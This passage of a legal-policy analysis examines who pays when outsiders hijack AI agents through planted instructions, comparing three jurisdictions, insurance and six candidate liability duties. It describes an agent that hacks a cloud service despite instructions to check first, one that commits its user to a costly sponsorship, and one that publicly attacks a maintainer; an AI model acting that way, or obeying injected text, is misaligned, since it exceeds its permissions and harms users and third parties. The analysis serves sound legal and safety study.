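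China's industry ministry warned in February 2026 that badly configured copies of OpenClaw exposed their users to attack, and told organisations to check whether their agents were reachable from the internet and to strengthen access controls. The warning created no right to compensation, but under China's Personal Information Protection Law, an organisation that harms someone by mishandling their data is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault.

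### What insurers cover

Many business policies still do not mention AI, so whether they cover an exploited agent depends on general wording that insurers wrote for people and ordinary software. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest one will not pay under a general liability policy for injury, property damage or certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

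Cyber insurance is more likely to help, because it usually covers the cost of a data breach and claims from the people affected. But many policies require a security failure or unauthorised access. An agent that follows a planted instruction uses access its deployer gave it, so an insurer might argue that the access was authorised. A similar dispute can arise over cover for fraudulent payments if the policy refers to deceiving an employee. Since 2024 the insurer Coalition has reduced the first uncertainty by stating in its policies that security failures include those caused by AI.

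A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance for agents to an audit against its own security standard. These products are for businesses, and there is little public information about how claims under them have been handled.

### One hijacked agent in three places

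Suppose a letting agency with ten employees runs an unattended agent that reads its mailbox. A year ago Maria applied for a flat, sent a scan of her passport and was turned down. An exploiter emails the agent a planted instruction, and the agent forwards Maria's documents to the exploiter, who uses them to take over her cryptocurrency account and steal $8,000. No bank will refund the money, and nobody can find the exploiter.

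Now suppose the hijacked agent also sends a fake bill from the agency's real address to Daniel, who has never dealt with the agency and whose details it does not hold. He pays the exploiter $8,000. The table shows each victim's likely legal position against the agency.

| Place | Maria's best claim | Who must prove whether security was adequate | Daniel's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Failure to secure a customer's data | Maria | Probably no claim |
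| Germany | Compensation under the GDPR | The agency | Probably no claim |
| Singapore | Breach of the data protection act | Maria | Possible claim in negligence, but untested |

#### California

California requires businesses to take reasonable measures to protect certain personal details, including passport numbers, and lets customers sue if a business's failure to do so causes them a loss. Maria probably counts as a customer because she gave the agency her details to get a service. She would have to prove that the agency's precautions were unreasonable, for example because its agent could send attachments to any address without approval. The agency is too small to be covered by another rule, under which a business with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue could owe her between $107 and $799 without proof of any financial loss.

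Maria could also sue the agency for negligence. If she won, it might have to pay her whole financial loss even though the exploiter was more to blame, because California holds each wrongdoer liable for all of a victim's economic damages. Daniel's negligence claim would probably fail because careless defendants generally owe strangers no duty to prevent purely financial loss. For that reason, the state's Supreme Court in 2019 rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

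#### Germany

Maria's position is strongest in Germany, because the agency has to prove that its security was appropriate. She can recover the stolen money and may receive compensation for losing control of her documents. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that such a loss of control is itself damage, but suggested only about €100 in a case where strangers had collected people's details from Facebook.

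Daniel can't claim under the GDPR because the agency did not leak his data. The general duty of care in the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, but does not protect against purely financial loss. Neither victim could recover the stolen money from the developer under the Product Liability Directive, since both losses are purely financial. If the agent had instead sent Daniel a file that erased his family photographs, he might have a claim against the developer, but only if the developer had placed the software on the market after 9 December 2026.

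#### Singapore

Maria can sue if the agency's failure to make reasonable security arrangements directly caused her loss, and the country's highest court has held that emotional distress counts as loss. She would have to prove the failure herself unless the regulator had already found one. If the agency had ignored the advice on limiting access in IMDA's framework, that would help her case.

Daniel has a better chance in Singapore than in the other two places. Since a 2007 decision, its courts have used one test of duty for every kind of loss, including purely financial loss. A duty exists if the harm was foreseeable, the parties were closely enough connected and no policy reason counts against it. The second requirement is still a serious obstacle, because the agency had no connection with Daniel until its agent wrote to him.

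#### Proving where the leak came from

In all three places, Maria also has to show that the exploiter got her passport scan from this agency. She may have also sent it to several landlords, a bank and an employer. The best evidence is the agent's log, which the agency controls. In Germany she can use the GDPR to ask who received her data, but German courts order parties to disclose far fewer documents than American courts do. In California she could demand the log before trial in an ordinary lawsuit, but not in small claims court, which is cheaper and can hear a case of this size.

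If the mailbox had belonged to a friend of Maria's who ran the agent at home for personal use, Maria would lose her best claim in every row of the table. The GDPR and Singapore's act exempt purely personal activities, and California's security law applies to businesses. She would be left with negligence or privacy claims against someone who may have no insurance and little money, and who may not have understood that such an attack was possible.

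## Possible duties for agent deployers, tested on the same cases

Daniel, who paid a fake bill from an agency he had never dealt with, would probably have no claim in two of the three places just compared. A new duty on deployers could give him one. The proposals range from leaving everything to contracts to making deployers, or their suppliers, pay for the harm from every successful attack.

### Six candidate duties

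These simplified duties concern harm that an outsider causes by exploiting an agent. Existing laws, such as those on personal data, would still apply.

- Contract only: the deployer owes nothing except what it has promised in a contract.
- Notice: once a credible warning about its agent arrives, the deployer has two days, say, to fix the weakness or suspend the agent. If it does neither, it pays for any later harm.
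- Reasonable care: the deployer pays for harm that a precaution worth its cost would have prevented, including purely financial loss to strangers.
- Fines: an authority can fine the deployer of an unsecured agent even if nobody has exploited it. It waives the fine if the deployer has documented a published list of precautions.
- Strict liability: the deployer pays for all the harm, however careful it was, and must carry insurance.
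- Developer liability: the developer pays, unless the harm came from a risk that the deployer understood and chose to take. In that case the deployer pays.

### What scholars propose

Herbosch would combine reasonable care for deployers with strict liability for developers. The care a deployer owes would rise with its expertise and with what the developer had told it. A well-informed doctor who relies on a simple scan-reading tool would face nearly strict liability, while the deployer of a very complex system would owe less. Developers would escape strict liability if the deployer had made an informed choice to take the risk. Where the public gets much of an agent's benefit, Herbosch suggests spreading the losses through compulsory insurance or subsidies.

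*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that many legal rules depend on intention, which AI agents lack. It proposes holding the people who design, deploy and use agents to objective standards, so that they can't escape liability because the software had no intent to harm.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends a negligence standard for developers of general-purpose models, partly because strict liability would make them responsible for too many misuses. If a beginner learned enough programming from a model to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, few people would expect the developer to repay the wallet's owner. The example is less persuasive for deployers, because a hijacked agent uses the deployer's own access.

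Two changes that Ramakrishnan proposes for developers could also help people harmed by hijacked agents if courts applied them to deployers. The first would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when an agent does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The second would let a victim who showed that an agent had clearly malfunctioned put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Under the first change, Daniel could argue that sending him a fake bill would be fraud if a person did it. The agency would answer that its agent was more like an honest clerk whom a fraudster had deceived, so the wider duty might not help Daniel.

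Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, concentrates on developers. Under the paper's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent would have to:

- ask for confirmation before any high-risk action;
- show how certain it is and where its information came from;
- check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal;
- keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Requiring the agent to ask for confirmation would have prevented this and would also stop many hijackings, but an agent that must wait all night for an answer can't really work unattended. If users knowingly turn confirmations off, Yao would give them more of the blame but would not automatically excuse the developer.

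In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule for AI liability. They expect negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each to suit some uses of AI, and they think a general immunity modelled on Section 230 would usually be unworkable.

Desai (2026) comes closest to opposing new duties, arguing that modern software engineering already addresses several of the concerns about agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, thinks the law should treat an agent as acting for whoever deploys it, because otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing staff with software. That is a good argument for making deployers answer for their agents' own mistakes, but a weaker one when an outsider has hijacked the agent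 by deceiving it. Krook would extend strict liability to the criminal law for users who take risks that are common knowledge.

### The divided Singapore group

IMDA's discussion paper tests negligence and strict liability on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and tells it to check with her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data she has not already approved. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers suffer identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the hack as something it should check with Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

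Under negligence law, the victims might recover nothing, because Alice, Y and the model's developer could all have taken reasonable care and might be too remote from the victims to owe them a duty. The group considered judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and noted that watching the agent constantly could be a heavy burden for her.

Strict liability would spare victims a technical dispute about fault. One version would let them claim from any of several listed parties, or from one that pays first and then recovers from the others. Some members welcomed this. Others feared that liability would have no clear limits, that users would become careless, and that careful companies would get no credit. Supporters replied that anyone who deploys an agent knows it is unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping damages, covering only high-risk uses, and limiting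 claims to victims one or two steps away from the agent.

The group made no recommendation, although most members thought the common law could deal with many cases. The group's members came from government, universities, law firms and industry, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Nobody hijacks Alice's agent. If a planted message had caused the hack, the victims could cite years of public warnings about hijacking, but they would also have to explain why Alice or Y should pay for a criminal's act.

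### Five cases

The six duties produce different results in the following invented cases. In each one, nobody can find the exploiter.

- Volunteer: a programmer who maintains a free program lets an agent sort problem reports from the public. The agent has access to the publishing key, which it does not need. An exploiter hijacks it, steals the key and releases an altered version that steals $40,000 from users.
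- Hobbyist: a forgotten agent, built on free software, still runs on a home computer with a year-old flaw. An exploiter takes it over and cheats the hobbyist's friend out of $5,000.
- Bank: a bank has taken every known precaution, but a new kind of attack makes its agent send false payment requests to 200 people who are not its customers. They lose $400,000.
- Firm: a recruitment firm has twice discovered that strangers hijacked its agent, and has changed nothing. A third exploiter steals job applicants' identity documents and uses them to take $60,000.
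- Chain: a travel company's agent passes a task to a booking company's agent, which asks a payment company's agent to pay. Text planted in a hotel listing hijacks the booking agent, and a traveller loses $3,000.

The first table shows who bears the loss.

| Duty | Volunteer | Hobbyist | Bank | Firm | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | Users | Friend | Recipients | Applicants | Traveller, unless the travel company promised a refund |
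| Notice | Users | Friend | Recipients | Firm | Traveller, unless the travel company promised a refund |
| Reasonable care | Volunteer, if able to pay | Hobbyist, if able to pay | Recipients | Firm | Any careless deployer |
| Fines | Users; volunteer owes a fine | Friend; hobbyist owes a fine | Recipients | Applicants; firm owes a fine | Traveller; careless deployers owe fines |
| Strict liability | Volunteer's insurer | Hobbyist's insurer, if there is one | Bank or its insurer | Firm or its insurer | The deployers or their insurers |
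| Developer liability | Developer, unless the volunteer understood the risk | Perhaps the friend, if the free software has no developer who can pay | Developer | Firm | Developer of the booking agent |

The second table covers only legal consequences. The first entry in each cell shows whether the deployer had a reason to take precautions for strangers' benefit. The second shows whether it would report the attack, assuming it reports only when doing so does it no harm.

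| Duty | Volunteer | Bank | Firm | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | No; yes | No; yes | No; yes | Only if it promised refunds; mostly yes |
| Notice | Only after a warning; yes | Only after a warning; yes | Yes; no | Only after a warning; yes |
| Reasonable care | Yes; no | Yes; yes | Yes; no | Yes; only careful deployers |
| Fines | Yes; no | Yes; yes | Yes; no | Yes; only careful deployers |
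| Strict liability | Yes, if the premium reflects care; no | Yes; no | Yes; no | Yes; no |
| Developer liability | Only for risks it understands; perhaps | Little; yes | Yes; no | Little; yes |

The second table omits the hobbyist because the answer is the same under every duty. Someone who has forgotten an agent does not think about securing it and does not notice the attack.

No rule could have made the bank take a precaution that nobody knew about, so the main question is who should bear the $400,000 loss. Strict liability puts it on the bank, which profits from the agent and can spread the cost, while a duty of reasonable care leaves it with 200 strangers because the bank was careful. The attack's novelty alone would not excuse the bank, because courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about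 agents that injure people, likewise argues that a new or obscure chain of events should not excuse defendants.

Every duty except the contract-only one makes the firm pay damages or a fine, which also gives it a reason to hide the third attack. To get such a firm to report, a legislator would have to penalize concealment or lower the damages for deployers who report.

The traveller may not be able to tell which agent in the chain failed. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that holding only the coordinating agent liable gives nobody a reason to improve the others. A company can also be careless in choosing or supervising the agents it relies on. If courts can't separate the causes, they may hold each responsible party liable for the full loss, so the traveller could recover $3,000 from whichever one she finds. That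 company would then have to pursue the others, ideally under contracts that already divide the loss. This could be hard on a company that was only slightly careless if the others are insolvent.

### Objections and replies

A contract-only rule leaves strangers unprotected because they have no contract with the deployer. Defenders of the rule can reply, following Desai, that better engineering will reduce the problem without lawsuits. But that engineering protects people only if deployers use it, and neither the firm nor the hobbyist did.

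A notice duty doesn't protect the first victim, and it rewards deployers who don't read their logs. But it is a light burden for volunteers and hobbyists, who can't follow every security bulletin but can act on a message about their own agent. If a warning counted as received once it reached a published contact address, deployers would gain less by not looking.

Victims seldom have the evidence to prove that a deployer failed to take reasonable care, and an expert witness could cost more than the $5,000 the hobbyist's friend lost. To ease that burden, Yao would let courts count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would pressure the deployer to explain itself. The Singapore group also raised the idea of simpler, faster dispute procedures for consumers. These changes would make a duty of reasonable care easier to enforce, but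 a careful deployer with poor records might then have to pay as if it were strictly liable.

Fines do not compensate victims, and agents are harder to inspect than lorries. But fines can influence deployers before any attack happens, including deployers who could never pay full damages.

Under strict liability, insurers may refuse to cover losses that have no clear limit. If they did, making insurance compulsory would amount to banning agents. A cap on damages would make insurance easier to sell but leave some victims with less than they lost. Careful deployers would have fewer successful attacks to pay for, so the objection that strict liability gives them no credit is weaker.

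Developer liability can make deployers careless about things a developer cannot see, such as medical records in a mailbox. Herbosch's exception for informed choices limits that problem only if the developer has explained the risk. Ramakrishnan also points out that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers, although society relies on them to find them. Ramakrishnan proposes regulating in advance, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers do this work.

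### Whether full compliance should excuse a deployer

There is little point in fining a deployer that has done everything on the official list if an exploiter still succeeds, as Britain's penalties for careful lorry drivers showed.

It is harder to decide whether compliance should also excuse the deployer from compensating victims. A full excuse gives deployers a strong reason to comply and lets them report attacks safely. But the bank's victims would get nothing, and the firm might also avoid paying if the list omitted the weakness that strangers had already exploited twice. Compliance could instead create a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut by showing that the deployer knew about a specific problem. The firm would then have to pay but the bank would not, so compensation for the bank's victims would have to come from elsewhere, such as a fund that all deployers pay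 into.

Matthew Scherer's proposal, which Ramakrishnan summarises, would ordinarily apply strict liability to AI that a public agency had not certified as safe. Companies would therefore have a reason to seek certification, though it would not give them complete immunity. But certifying an agent as sold would reveal little about the safety of the permissions a deployer later gives it, so certification would need to cover the deployer's set-up as well.

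### Who writes and updates the list

Developers know most about which safeguards work on their models, and Herbosch and the Singapore group both want them to explain an agent's limits to its users. But a developer that wrote the official list of safeguards could make it so long that almost every deployer would be in breach, and then blame deployers for every attack. The Singapore group similarly worried that companies could use disclaimers to pass the risk from one to the next until it reached the user.

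A public security agency would have less of a conflict of interest, though it may learn of new attacks later than developers do. A statute could set the lasting requirements, such as narrow access, logs, updates and switching off unused agents. The agency could publish short technical instructions with the date each takes effect, and courts would apply the version in force on the day of the attack.

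Yao argues that courts can check whether an agent has features such as approval gates and logs without expertise in machine learning. They can, but a feature may exist without working well, as when people approve requests without reading them. The agency would need to test whether the features work. If each deployer had to pay for its own tests, the cost would be hardest on small deployers.

### Hobbyists, volunteers and companies

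The hobbyist's friend would have lost the same $5,000 if the agent had belonged to a company. The reason to ask less of hobbyists is that they know less and can do less. Herbosch's sliding scale and the "reasonable non-technical user" both reflect this, though the Singapore group warned that sorting users by sophistication could become unwieldy. A scale based on what deployers actually know would reward those who ignore warnings, so it makes more sense to base it on what someone in their position ought to know.

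Even a low standard would require the hobbyist to switch off the forgotten agent, because switching off unused software takes no special skill. But software that stopped automatically after a month without contact from its deployer would protect the friend better than any of the six duties, because it would not depend on the hobbyist's memory.

The volunteer understands the danger, so a scale based on expertise would set a high standard of care. Yet the volunteer earns nothing from the program, and a $40,000 judgment could lead others to abandon projects that many people use. Herbosch's argument for spreading losses when the public gets much of the benefit fits this case well. A public subsidy or the companies that rely on the program could pay for the volunteer's insurance. It would still be fair to expect the volunteer to keep the publishing key away from an agent that reads strangers'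 reports, since this takes almost no effort.

### Tracing an agent to its deployer

A victim has to find the deployer to recover anything from it. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret, so new technical and legal infrastructure is needed. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), compares agents with companies, Hindu idols and rivers that have legal personality. Those have always acted through human officeholders who can be found and questioned, but some AI agents have no identifiable person in that position.

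Yao recounts that in February 2026, an agent in a set-up like OpenClaw published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the agent's code contribution was rejected. The person who ran the agent came forward, but few deployers facing a large claim are likely to.

Without a confession, the victim has to follow the records. An email or payment leads to an account, and the account's provider may know who opened it. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the supplier may also know which customer was using it at the time. The victim may need a court order for each step, perhaps in different countries, and someone who lost $5,000 will often give up.

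Attaching an ID to each of an agent's actions would shorten the search. Gabison and Xian suggest that agent IDs could support a system of sanctions for misbehaving agents. Criminals who run their own agents would omit or forge the IDs. But a hijacked agent normally acts through its deployer's real accounts, so it would usually carry its real ID. An exploiter who took over the whole machine could remove the ID, and people could also strip the ID feature out of free software. A public registry would reveal who uses agents, so the registry could keep the names private and release them only by court order.

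IDs don't help if the harm leaves no message or payment to trace. A leaked passport scan like Maria's carries no agent ID. Yao's rule on missing logs would not show which of the organisations that held the scan leaked it, and it would be unfair to presume they all did. The victim then depends on the responsible deployer to notice the leak and report it.
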